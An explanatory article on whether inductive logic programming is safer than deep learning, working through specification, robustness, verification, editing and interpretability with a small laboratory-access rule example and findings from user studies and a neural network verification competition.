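# Is inductive logic programming safer than deep learning?

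## What inductive logic programming is and what the 2021 paper asked

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that takes examples and background knowledge written in logic and returns a logic program, a set of rules that a person can read and a computer can run. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton named the field in 1991. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2022) describe its goal as learning a set of logical rules that generalises the training examples.

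Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image generators, fits the numerical weights of a many-layered neural network. Those weights are hard to read, whereas ILP produces a list of explicit rules. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2021) examined whether this makes ILP safer by comparing it with deep learning on six safety properties. They found advantages in the narrow domains where ILP works, and serious limits outside them.

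### Learning a rule from four people

Suppose a laboratory wants a rule for who may enter. Ann and Dee have had safety training and work under supervision. Bob has only the training, and Cy has only the supervision. Ann and Dee may enter; Bob and Cy may not. An ILP user would write down what is known about the four people as facts:

`trained(ann).  trained(bob).  trained(dee).`
`supervised(ann).  supervised(cy).  supervised(dee).`

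These six facts are the background knowledge, B. The words `trained` and `supervised` are predicates, or names for properties or relations. The user also supplies two positive examples, `permit(ann)` and `permit(dee)`, and two negative ones, `permit(bob)` and `permit(cy)`. The system must define `permit` so that the positive examples follow from B and the negative ones do not.

Inductive logic programming expresses the rules it learns as clauses. A clause has a head and a body, and its head is true whenever every condition in its body is true. In `permit(X) ← trained(X)`, the arrow means "if" and X stands for anyone. One common way to search for a clause is to start with the most general one, which has no conditions, and add conditions until it no longer applies to the wrong people.

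| Candidate clause | Who gets in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `permit(X) ←` | Ann, Bob, Cy, Dee | wrong about Bob and Cy |
| `permit(X) ← trained(X)` | Ann, Bob, Dee | wrong about Bob |
| `permit(X) ← supervised(X)` | Ann, Cy, Dee | wrong about Cy |
| `permit(X) ← trained(X), supervised(X)` | Ann, Dee | right about all four |

Each row of the table depends on a small proof. Riguzzi's lecture slides, *Inductive Logic Programming*, describe the test as an attempt to derive the example from the background knowledge together with the candidate clause. In the second row, putting `bob` in place of X turns the clause into `permit(bob) ← trained(bob)`. Since `trained(bob)` is in B, `permit(bob)` follows, but `permit(bob)` is a negative example, so the clause fails. With the last clause, the same substitution also requires `supervised(bob)`, which B does not contain, so `permit(bob)` cannot be derived.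 Logic programs ordinarily treat whatever they cannot derive as false, so the clause excludes Bob.

Four candidates are easy to check by hand. With twenty such predicates in B there would be 2²⁰ possible bodies, a little over a million, and relations between people would add many more. ILP systems therefore exploit the fact that clauses have an order of generality. The usual version is called θ-subsumption. Treat a clause as the set of its parts, the head and the negated conditions. Clause C then subsumes clause D if some substitution θ of terms for variables gives

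Cθ ⊆ D.

The one-condition clause about training subsumes the two-condition clause because every part of the first appears in the second. Adding a condition to a clause never admits anyone new, so if a clause excludes Ann, every longer version of it excludes her too. If a clause wrongly admits Bob, every more general clause also admits him. Riguzzi's slides also show that subsumption misses some logical consequences. For example, applying "X is even if half of X is even" twice gives "X is even if a quarter of X is even", but no substitution turns the first clause into part of the second.

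Popper, an ILP system by Cropper and Morel (2021), uses failures in this way. It proposes a program, tests it, and turns each failure into constraints on what it may propose next. It stops when a program entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or when no candidates remain. In their experiments on toy games, robot strategies and list transformations, the constraints drastically improved learning. Cropper and Hocquette later had a system work out from B, before the search began, which rules could never succeed. For instance, if no number is both even and odd, the system can skip any rule that requires a number to be both. This cut learning times by up to 97%.

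A program consisting of only the two facts `permit(ann)` and `permit(dee)` also fits all four examples, but it is useless for a fifth person. A preference for short programs would not exclude it, because it has two parts and the rule in the table's last row has three. Banning the learned program from naming individuals would rule it out. Such restrictions are part of the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to pick one general model from finitely many examples. With the ban in place, the learned program, M, is the single clause `permit(X) ← trained(X), supervised(X)`.

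Rules can also link several people, and for these, logic is more useful than a table of attributes. Cerna (2026), in *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale*, gives facts about who is whose mother or father and asks for a definition of "grandparent". The four positive examples are a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. A program could use a separate clause for each. A system with predicate invention could instead create a new predicate, true of X and Y when X is the mother or father of Y, and define "grandparent" by using it twice. The new predicate means "parent", a concept the user never supplied, and the system would give it an arbitrary name.

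### What a neural network stores instead

A neural network can learn the laboratory rule as well. Give it two inputs, t for training and s for supervision, each 1 or 0, and let it open the door when a weighted sum is above zero. Training starts from arbitrary weights and nudges them, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. It might end with

3.1t + 2.7s − 4.4 > 0.

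Ann and Dee score 1.4 and get in. Bob scores −1.3 and Cy −1.7. Weights of 10 and 10 with an offset of −15 would sort the four people the same way, and so would infinitely many other choices.

In a network this small, a reader can still recover the word "and" from the numbers. In a network with billions of weights, no single number stands for training or supervision, and what the network has learned about either is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. The ILP system outputs a sentence in the same language as its inputs. *Inductive Logic Programming*, an early introduction to the field, lists this single representation for examples, background knowledge and hypotheses among the attractions of logic programs. The system can therefore add a learned clause directly to B. After learning `permit`, for example, it could use it as a condition in a later rule about who may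 operate the laser.

The two approaches have also differed in how much data they need. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), an earlier survey with almost the same title as Cropper and Dumančić's, contrasts deep learning, which needs a lot of data, with ILP systems, which learn from a handful of examples and often from one. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a standard deep learning model that learns "less than" on handwritten digits but fails on pairs of digits it has not seen. Both comparisons concern networks that learn one task from scratch. Large pretrained language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, so the difference in data needs is now a weaker argument for ILP.

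### From a slogan to six properties

The argument that readable rules lead to safe systems predates modern deep learning. In March 2002, AAAI (now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) held a symposium on safe learning agents in Palo Alto. The symposium volume, *Safe Learning Agents*, includes the paper "Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!", which argues that a safe learning agent is one whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. According to the paper, non-symbolic methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, are poor candidates because they rely on emergence. It concludes that designers should build safe agents with logic-based methods, including ILP.

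That argument depends largely on how it defines safety. If "safe" means predictable and analysable, a learner that returns rules has an advantage from the start. Leech and colleagues chose a wider definition and asked about each part separately.

Their project began in the AI Safety Research Program (UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, 2021), which brought students and junior researchers together from October 2019 to March 2020. Schoots was a doctoral student at the UKRI centre. According to the program's *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied with research proposals and 20 took part. They formed six teams at a workshop near Oxford, worked remotely for ten weeks, and met again near Prague to draft technical reports. Leech puts his work on the ILP paper at 100 hours.

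Schoots presented the paper on 8 February 2021 at SafeAI 2021, an online workshop attached to that year's AAAI conference. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, report that the workshop received 44 submissions, had each peer-reviewed by at least two reviewers, and accepted 13 full papers, including this one. The paper surveys existing work on ILP and deep learning and adds some formal definitions, chiefly of robustness to changes in the input and of editing a model after training. It reports no new experiments, so its comparisons are only as strong as the earlier studies and logical arguments behind them.

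The paper's framework comes from Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who in 2018, with colleagues on DeepMind's safety team, divided technical AI safety into three areas. Specification concerns what a system should do. Robustness concerns whether it keeps doing that when conditions change. Assurance is the ability to check and correct what it does. Leech and colleagues count a machine learning system as safe when its designers have specified its goals correctly, it acts robustly on those goals, and people have assurance of both.

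This standard is demanding because all three conditions must hold together. Suppose the laboratory also bars anyone with a weakened immune system, and none of the four people has one. The learned rule would fit every example and anyone could read it, but it would be wrong because it leaves out the immune system condition. Readability would help someone who knows the policy notice the omission, but it would not correct the rule.

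Within this framework Leech and colleagues examined six properties. Each has a counterpart at the laboratory door:

| Property | The question at the laboratory door |
|---|---|
| Ease of model specification | Can the user demand in advance that no untrained person ever gets in? |
| Robustness to input change | If someone renames a predicate or alters one example, does the rule stay much the same? |
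| Control over inductive bias | Can the user decide what kinds of rule the system may return? |
| Verification of specifications | Can an inspector prove that the finished rule admits no untrained person? |
| Post-hoc model editing | Can the laboratory add a condition without running the learner again? |
| Interpretability | Can a reader tell from the rule who will get in? |

The last three serve assurance. Leech and colleagues suspected that ILP would do best there, because often the learning itself, as well as its result, uses symbols that people can follow. Control over inductive bias fits the scheme less neatly. Inductive bias is how a learner chooses among models that fit the data equally well, and a poor choice can undermine both specification and robustness.

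Any general answer to these questions has to allow for how much ILP systems differ. Leech and colleagues treat ILP as one thing for convenience, but they note that systems vary in search strategy, target logic, how they handle noise, whether they are guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, and whether they can invent predicates.

Suppose a clerk in the laboratory example wrongly records a fifth person, Eve, as refused, though she has both training and supervision. Because of this noise, no clause built from the two predicates can separate Eve from Ann. A system that requires a perfect fit finds no rule, while one that tolerates noise can return the old rule with one error. The second system is more useful with real records, but its user can no longer assume that the program fits every example.

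The target logic matters just as much, because a guarantee that holds for one kind of system may fail for another. Many ILP systems produce programs in Prolog, which can express any computation, and for some questions about a Prolog program, no procedure is guaranteed to find an answer. Programs in Datalog, a restricted language without function symbols, always finish on a finite set of facts, but Datalog can express less than Prolog.

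The paper's abstract makes weaker claims in its later version. The earlier version lists seven properties, the six above and transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. It says that ILP "satisfies" many of them in some domains. The later version omits transfer learning and says only that ILP could satisfy many of the properties in its home domains. The doctoral centre's notice of 16 February 2021 already uses the weaker verb. Neither abstract explains the changes.

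"Satisfies" describes existing systems, while "could satisfy" also includes work that nobody has done yet. The phrase "home domains" further limits the claim to problems whose data already come as symbols. The laboratory example qualifies only because somebody typed in `trained(ann)`. A door that relied on camera footage would need another system to produce that fact first, and the proof that keeps Bob outside would be no more reliable than that system.

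## Why learned logic programs may be easier to specify, check and correct

When the facts about each visitor already exist as symbols, an ILP user can state requirements, restrict what the system may learn, and prove properties of the result. Leech and colleagues make their strongest case for ILP on specification, robustness, inductive bias, verification and editing. The laboratory examples used here to test that case do not come from their paper. They are small enough to check by hand, and they show that several of the advantages hold only under certain conditions.

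### Putting a requirement into the background knowledge

An ILP user writes requirements in the same logic as the data. Leech and colleagues distinguish two levels of agreement. A learned program M is weakly consistent if B and M together do not entail a contradiction:

B ∧ M ⊭ False.

It is strongly consistent if this remains true after the positive examples, E⁺, join them:

B ∧ M ∧ E⁺ ⊭ False.

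Usage varies. The teaching slides *Formal Setting for ILP* reserve "strong consistency" for agreement with the negative examples.

To impose a requirement s, the user writes it in first-order logic and adds it to B. The learner then rejects any program that contradicts s, because that program also contradicts B. At the laboratory, s might be "only trained people may enter", written as permit(X) → trained(X).

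If Cy is left out of the data, the rule `permit(X) ← supervised(X)` still admits Ann and Dee and excludes Bob. Everyone it admits from the data has training, so it agrees with s. A system that prefers short programs will return this rule because it is shorter than the correct one. If Cy then arrives with supervision but no training, the rule will admit Cy.

Adding s to B constrained the rule only for the people whom B describes. If s stays in the running program and the software treats missing facts as false, the conflict shows up when Cy arrives. The result is worse if the software treats s as an ordinary implication, because it then infers from `permit(cy)` that Cy has had the training.

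Deep learning usually handles requirements more loosely. Developers add a penalty for each violation to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The network may still violate a requirement if doing so lowers the error elsewhere. Leech and colleagues judged strict constraints computationally impractical for networks with millions of parameters. They also list cases in which ILP loses its advantage. A noise-tolerant system may violate requirements encoded as examples, probabilistic ILP can violate even weak consistency, and an incomplete search may miss a program that meets every requirement.

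Some requirements are hard to write in logic. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone will encode human values completely, because people disagree about them and how they apply depends on context. According to Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) suits ethical systems built on permissions and prohibitions, but not those that judge an action by its consequences.

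Several projects have therefore used ILP to learn ethical rules from cases. Dyoub and colleagues trace one line of work back to JEREMY, a program that chose whichever action gave the greatest net pleasure. Its developers responded to criticism of this single principle by building W.D., which weighs several duties against each other. Two related programs followed. MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication. W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl all use ILP to learn a relation `supersedes(A1,A2)`, which holds when action A1 is preferable to action A2.

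A reader can inspect such a rule and dispute it. But people chose the list of duties and judged the training cases, and the rule can be no better than those judgements. Dyoub and colleagues favour logic programming for machine ethics, yet they find none of the existing systems fully convincing and say there is no widely accepted model of moral judgement.

### What happens when the data change

Leech and colleagues define robustness as a property of the learner: a learner is robust if similar datasets lead it to similar hypotheses. Two datasets are similar when many of the same hypotheses fit both, with each hypothesis weighted by its complexity. Two hypotheses are similar when they would probably agree about a randomly sampled case. Two parameters, r_D and r_M, set how similar each pair must be.

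Superficial changes to the input do little harm. If someone renames `trained` to `q7`, the system returns the same rule with the new name, and if someone enters Ann twice, the rule doesn't change. The order of the examples can matter, though. In Metagol, for instance, it can determine which program the search finds first when several fit.

Duplicates can also affect a noise-tolerant system that counts errors. If the clerk's mistaken record that Eve was refused appears three times, the correct rule makes three errors, while an empty program that admits nobody makes only two, on Ann and Dee.

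Changes of content are more dangerous. Suppose the clerk mistakenly marks Cy as permitted. Ann, Cy and Dee are supervised and Bob is not, so the shortest fitting rule becomes `permit(X) ← supervised(X)`, which omits the training requirement. Tolerance for noise would not help, because the wrong rule is shorter than the right one and fits the data perfectly. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that negating one example can completely change the output, and *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) treats sensitivity to mislabelled data as a general weakness of ILP methods.

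This may not count as a failure under the formal definition. No program can both admit and refuse Cy, so if a hypothesis has to fit every example, the old and new datasets share no hypotheses and are therefore not similar.

An attacker can also fool a trained network with an adversarial input, which is altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, without changing the training data or the weights. This weakness comes with inputs such as images, where an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes at once. The laboratory rule is hard to attack this way because it takes two yes-or-no facts, and an attacker would have to falsify a whole fact. A network with the same two inputs would be just as hard to fool.

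Developers can train networks to resist these changes, with limited success. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for networks trained this way to classify small photographs. One network classified 57.19% of the test images correctly, but a verification tool could prove for only 35.49% of the images that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value shifted by up to 8/255 of its range.

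### Choosing what the learner may prefer

When Cy was missing from the data, two rules fitted and a preference for brevity picked the wrong one. That preference belongs to the learner's inductive bias. Leech and colleagues compare three kinds:

| Bias | ILP | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity: which fitting models the learner favours | A limit on program length | Poorly understood, apart from deliberate measures such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training |
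| Language: which models are possible | The target logic and the user's constraints | The network's architecture |
| Search: how the learner moves between models | The order of the search and the scoring of candidates | Small steps that reduce the error |

Language bias can correct the error that arises when Cy is missing from the data. If the user requires every clause about `permit` to include the condition `trained(X)`, the system cannot learn the rule about supervision alone. The shortest remaining rule, `permit(X) ← trained(X)`, wrongly admits Bob, so the system moves on to the correct rule even though Cy is not in the data. Every program that the system can write obeys this restriction, so it also covers people outside the data, which the requirement in B did not.

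Some systems go further and take templates from the user. Metagol works with metarules, such as

P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B),

and chooses only the predicates that replace P, Q and R. Putting "parent" in place of both Q and R gives the definition of a grandparent.

For the laboratory, a comparable template would be P(X) ← Q(X), R(X). With `permit` as P and two predicates available for Q and R, the system can produce only three different rules: training alone, supervision alone, or both. The template's author has therefore already made most of the decisions. Leech and colleagues warn that a heavily customised bias comes close to hand-coding the solution. Such a bias takes expert labour and may exclude the right answer. This template would do so if the laboratory also had to turn away people with weakened immune systems, because the correct rule would then need three conditions.

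A rough test is to count the substantially different programs that the bias allows before the examples are considered. If there are very few, the user has written the rule and the data have only confirmed it. That may be sensible for a safety requirement the user already knows, but it is weak evidence that ILP can learn safe rules.

ILP researchers Cropper and Dumančić call the choice of language bias a major challenge, and *Inductive logic programming at 30* notes that there is little work on how to choose metarules for a given task.

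### Proving something about the finished rule

To check whether a learned program M meets a requirement s, an inspector adds the negation of s to M and runs resolution. If resolution derives a contradiction, s follows from M.

Take "every trained, supervised adult may enter". To deny it is to say that some person, c, meets all three conditions and may not enter:

`trained(c)`, `supervised(c)`, `adult(c)`, `¬permit(c)`.

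Written as a set of alternatives, the learned clause is

`permit(X) ∨ ¬trained(X) ∨ ¬supervised(X)`.

Resolution cancels a statement against its negation:

1. Put c in place of X and cancel `permit(c)` against `¬permit(c)`. This leaves `¬trained(c) ∨ ¬supervised(c)`.
2. Cancel `¬trained(c)` against `trained(c)`. This leaves `¬supervised(c)`.
3. Cancel that against `supervised(c)`. Nothing remains, which is a contradiction.

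The proof never needed `adult(c)`. It covers everyone, including people who were not in the data.

The learned clause does not, however, prove that "only trained people may enter". The denial of this claim is that some person, d, may enter and has no training, written `permit(d)` and `¬trained(d)`. The clause also contains `permit` without a negation and `trained` with one, so resolution finds no opposites to cancel and stops without a contradiction. The clause gives a sufficient condition for entry but does not rule out others.

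The missing step is the convention that whatever a logic program cannot derive is false. Clark's completion, named after the computer scientist Keith Clark, writes that convention into the rule by replacing "if" with "if and only if":

permit(X) ↔ trained(X) ∧ supervised(X).

The inspector can now derive `trained(d)` from `permit(d)`. Since `trained(d)` contradicts the denial, the proof succeeds. Many safety requirements are prohibitions like this one and depend on the stronger reading. That reading is justified only if the door's software follows the same convention and nothing else can open the door.

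This check would have caught the bad rule that the system learned without Cy, before anyone used it. The rule's completion is permit(X) ↔ supervised(X), so the proof fails because `permit(d)` implies that d is supervised but not that d is trained.

For larger Datalog programs, how long a check takes depends on the kind of requirement. Checking a single "if" rule always finishes, because the inspector can invent a person who meets the conditions, as in the first proof, and see whether the program derives the conclusion. Krötzsch (2025), in *Database Theory*, classifies Datalog query answering as ExpTime-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the combined size of program and data. For a fixed program, the time grows only polynomially with the data.

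Prohibitions can be harder to check, because this means determining whether everyone whom one program admits also fits a second description, whatever the facts are. Database theorists call this containment. Shmueli (1993) proved in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* that no procedure can decide containment for every pair of Datalog queries. His proof translates grammars into Datalog, so a general test for containment would also determine whether one grammar can produce every string that another produces, which no algorithm can do for all grammars.

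This result doesn't apply to the laboratory's prohibition because "trained" is a plain condition. The undecidable cases need recursion in both descriptions, meaning rules that refer to themselves, such as "X answers to the director if X's supervisor does". When the second description is a finite list of alternatives without recursion, a procedure can decide the question, but *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014) gives a double exponential bound on its worst-case time. If the user writes that description as a more compact non-recursive program, the bound rises to a triple exponential.

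Leech and colleagues say that resolution can verify a learned program against an arbitrary Datalog specification. This works for rules that the program must entail, but not for every comparison between two programs. They also note that verification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks. ILP's advantage is practical and depends on learned programs being short.

A small neural network can be even easier to verify. In the two-input network described earlier, an untrained person scores at most 2.7 for supervision minus the offset of 4.4, which is −1.7. The door stays shut because this score is below zero. This proves "only trained people may enter" for all inputs between 0 and 1. The proof needs no completion, because a network gives an answer for every input.

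Size is the first obstacle to verifying neural networks. In 2021 Leech and colleagues reported that complete solvers, which always reach an answer given enough time, could handle networks with thousands of nodes, and incomplete methods could handle about 100,000. The tools have since improved a great deal. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The second-placed tool settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

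Ladner and colleagues nevertheless describe neural network verification as an open problem. Many of the competition's problems test only whether small changes to a single image can alter the network's answer. The vision transformers in its benchmark, which share their basic design with today's language models, had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every claim that a property holds. Resolution already produces a proof, and a reader can check the three steps above by hand.

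### Correcting the rule without learning it again

Leech and colleagues define post-hoc editing as finding a new version of a learned model that has some desired property, without rerunning the learner and ideally while changing the original model as little as possible. An editor can add or remove one clause of a logic program without changing the others.

Suppose the laboratory adds `permit(X) ← inspector(X)` to let safety inspectors in. Everyone who could enter before still can, so "every trained, supervised adult may enter" remains true. But "only trained people may enter" may now be false, because the new clause does not require inspectors to be trained. Deleting a clause can only shut people out, so any prohibition that held before still holds, but a guarantee that certain people may enter might not. As long as the program contains no negation, the editor therefore knows which proofs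 to rerun after a change.

Adding a clause cannot impose a prohibition. If the editor adds "nobody with a weakened immune system may enter" and leaves the old rule in place, the program contradicts itself as soon as a trained, supervised person with that condition arrives. Leech and colleagues allow for this by requiring that an added specification preserve consistency. The editor has to replace the old clause with a longer one:

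`permit(X) ← trained(X), supervised(X), immune_ok(X)`.

Changing `permit` also affects any other rule that uses it, such as one about who may operate the laser. The laboratory may not want that, but a text search will find every rule that mentions the predicate.

This kind of editing still takes skill. *Interactive Model Refinement in Relational Domains with Inductive Logic Programming* (2023) observes that existing systems require expertise in logic and presents a visual interface for specialists who lack it.

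Researchers can now alter a chosen fact in a language model by changing a small part of its weights, without retraining the whole model. The 2021 paper's description of neural networks as black boxes, in which further training gives little control over what exactly changes, is therefore now too pessimistic. But researchers still have to test for side effects, and large language models are far bigger than the networks that verifiers handled in the 2026 competition.

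Developers can combine correction with proof for much smaller networks. One benchmark in the competition contains networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify whether a controlled system will stay safe, with versions of each from before and after fine-tuning. The benchmark's developers also provide tools that use verification to guide training.

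## Whether learned rules are easier to understand than neural networks

Proving something about a rule, or correcting it, is useful only if someone has read the rule correctly. An inspector who misunderstands `trained` will prove the wrong requirement. Leech and colleagues argue that people can understand ILP's output better than a network's weights, and they base this on three meanings of transparency. Lipton separated these meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) because researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant.

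### Three meanings of transparency

A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, has an intuitive explanation. Each condition in the rule `permit(X) ← trained(X), supervised(X)` has such an explanation because a person chose the predicates. Leech and colleagues concede that a predicate the system invents may be counter-intuitive, but someone can still read its definition clause by clause.

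Simulatability is stricter, because a person must be able to take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every calculation from input to answer in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the laboratory rule, and anyone with a pencil can do it for the two-input network by computing 3.1t + 2.7s − 4.4, so size matters more than notation here. Lipton similarly denied that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

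Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to reach one answer. A decision tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million end points, but each decision takes only twenty steps. A logic program can be short but take many steps to apply. For example, two clauses define "ancestor" in terms of "parent": a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. Applying them may take a step for every generation in the family tree.

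A learning algorithm can also be transparent. Lipton's standard is a guarantee about training, such as the proof that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Leech and colleagues look instead at whether a user can follow the learning process. Each step of an ILP search changes a clause in a readable way, for example by dropping a condition, so a user can watch the rule change and trace the result to particular examples. Updates to a network's weights can't be followed in this way. But Leech and colleagues admit that following thousands of ILP steps is impractical.

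### What people can do with a learned program

Leech and colleagues cite a study of 16 people as evidence of simulatability. In it, an ILP program let users apply a concept that they could not infer themselves. The likely source is *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), but the 16 people in that work were computer science students at Imperial College London who took a pilot test to check the materials. The finding instead matches a later experiment with 43 students.

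In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie set three criteria for machine learning. A learner meets the weak criterion if it predicts better as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, as ILP systems do. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have studied only the data. Muggleton and colleagues built on this last criterion by defining a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying it briefly.

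Forty-three students at the University of Osnabrück took part in the experiment in December 2016. It disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry and had Metagol learn the relation's four rules from examples. Of the 22 students who first saw only the examples, one found the rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the concept before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 after. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, scored 4.33, a difference that was not statistically significant.

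This is good evidence that people can use a short program they could not have written. But all the students knew Prolog and logic, and they had only four rules to read. Nobody received another kind of help, such as an explanation of a neural network trained on the same examples, so the experiment cannot show which kind of model is easier to understand.

An earlier experiment, with 78 Osnabrück students, gives more evidence about what makes a program hard to read. The students studied programs for four family relations. Some saw the predicates `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. They answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation it defined.

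| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score | Mean score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Familiar predicate names made the programs easier to understand. Students who recognised a relation also answered more questions correctly, though being able to answer the questions may have helped them recognise the relation. The recursive program for "ancestor" was the hardest although it was short, as one would expect from Lipton's distinction between size and work.

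Some versions included an extra predicate, `p1`, meaning "parent", the kind a system with predicate invention might create. Using `p1` cuts the definition of great-grandparent from eight clauses to three. But scores improved only for great-grandparent, and only when the names were meaningless and the students answered the questions before naming the relation. Even then, the effect was marginal (p = 0.09).

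Showing people a longer rule can leave them worse off than showing them no rule. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports attempts to improve people's play at noughts and crosses by explaining a strategy that an ILP system had learned. The first three trials, with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands and randomly split 58 online participants of middling initial skill into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on example positions and learned which move was right. One group also saw the ILP system's strategy explained in words and pictures.

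The explanations helped in positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). These positions have a short rule, which is to choose a move that leaves the player with two lines that each need one more mark and the opponent with none. The group with explanations got worse in positions that took three moves to win (p = 0.005) and showed no benefit in positions that took one.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern by a "cognitive window". A rule has to be small enough to learn, and applying it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. They measure size by the number of programs that a learner would have to search through. With m templates, p predicates, at most j conditions per clause and n clauses, this number is

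mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

In the island game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 1,024 possible programs with two clauses and about a million with four. Judging by the participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online group could manage two clauses and a group of students could manage four. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion possible programs. The theory fits the results, but Ai and colleagues took the limits of two and four from the same experiments they were explaining, and the student group had only 13 members.

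The most recent trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from explanations in its main analysis. An ILP system learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible locations. With eight locations, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 for a split of seven and one. Language models then turned the learned programs into plain English. Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All of them then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

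The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, only the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits, but that comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier trials, but those ratings did not reliably predict whether people would learn from the explanations. Better models have since become available and might write more useful explanations.

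Leech and colleagues think ILP programs usually don't need a separate explanation, because the programs are already readable. In both of the later trials, however, the researchers translated the programs before showing them to the public. A trained inspector may not need a translation, but a visitor the door didn't open for probably does. Muggleton and Ute Schmid co-authored all three papers, so this evidence comes largely from one group of researchers.

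### Whether the labels do the work

These trials measured whether people could use a program, but did not test whether its symbols corresponded to anything in the world. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that interpretability is about this correspondence, and that symbolic models have no advantage over neural networks in achieving it.

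Wentworth's example is a causal diagram. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the model would make the same predictions if they were random strings. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

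A researcher interpreting a neural network might look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees. Wentworth argues that a researcher interpreting a symbolic model has to do equivalent work, ignoring the label "tree" and checking whether the labelled node really tracks trees. On this view, we are no better at interpreting symbolic models than neural networks. Wentworth even thinks it is somewhat lucky that deep learning succeeded, because people are not tempted to think they understand unlabelled networks.

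The laboratory rule fits this argument. Renaming `trained` does not change the rule's results. This counted in ILP's favour as robustness, but it also means that the word "trained" contributes nothing to what the system computes.

Lipton describes a medical case in which a familiar word could have misled people. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. The model's "risk" therefore meant risk under the usual treatment. Staff who took it as a measure of how urgently a patient needed care would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that was saving them.

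Some readers replied that Wentworth had confused following how a model reaches its answer with knowing what its symbols stand for. A person can follow the steps without knowing what the symbols mean. Some of the Osnabrück students who saw meaningless names did this, describing the grandparent program in terms such as "X and Y are connected via an internode." Following the computation is useful by itself. One commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It doesn't reliably detect trees, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail on bare branches in winter.

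The Osnabrück materials also come close to the test Wentworth has in mind, which is to strip the labels and try to recover the meanings. Most of the 16 students in the pilot managed this, but the programs had at most eight clauses and defined familiar relations.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of the post, but his main complaint was about size. He argued that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that people will understand neither if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. His argument favours ILP on small problems, where its programs have a handful of clauses.

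Another commenter argued that it helps to know the procedure that runs a model. If researchers discovered that a neural network was using a known method of inference on a large web of probabilities, they would count it as great progress, even if they still couldn't read the web itself. Users of an explicit model know the method from the start, so they have fewer places to search for dangerous computation. The same is true of ILP, especially when the target logic is Datalog, which leaves less room for unwanted computation than Prolog does.

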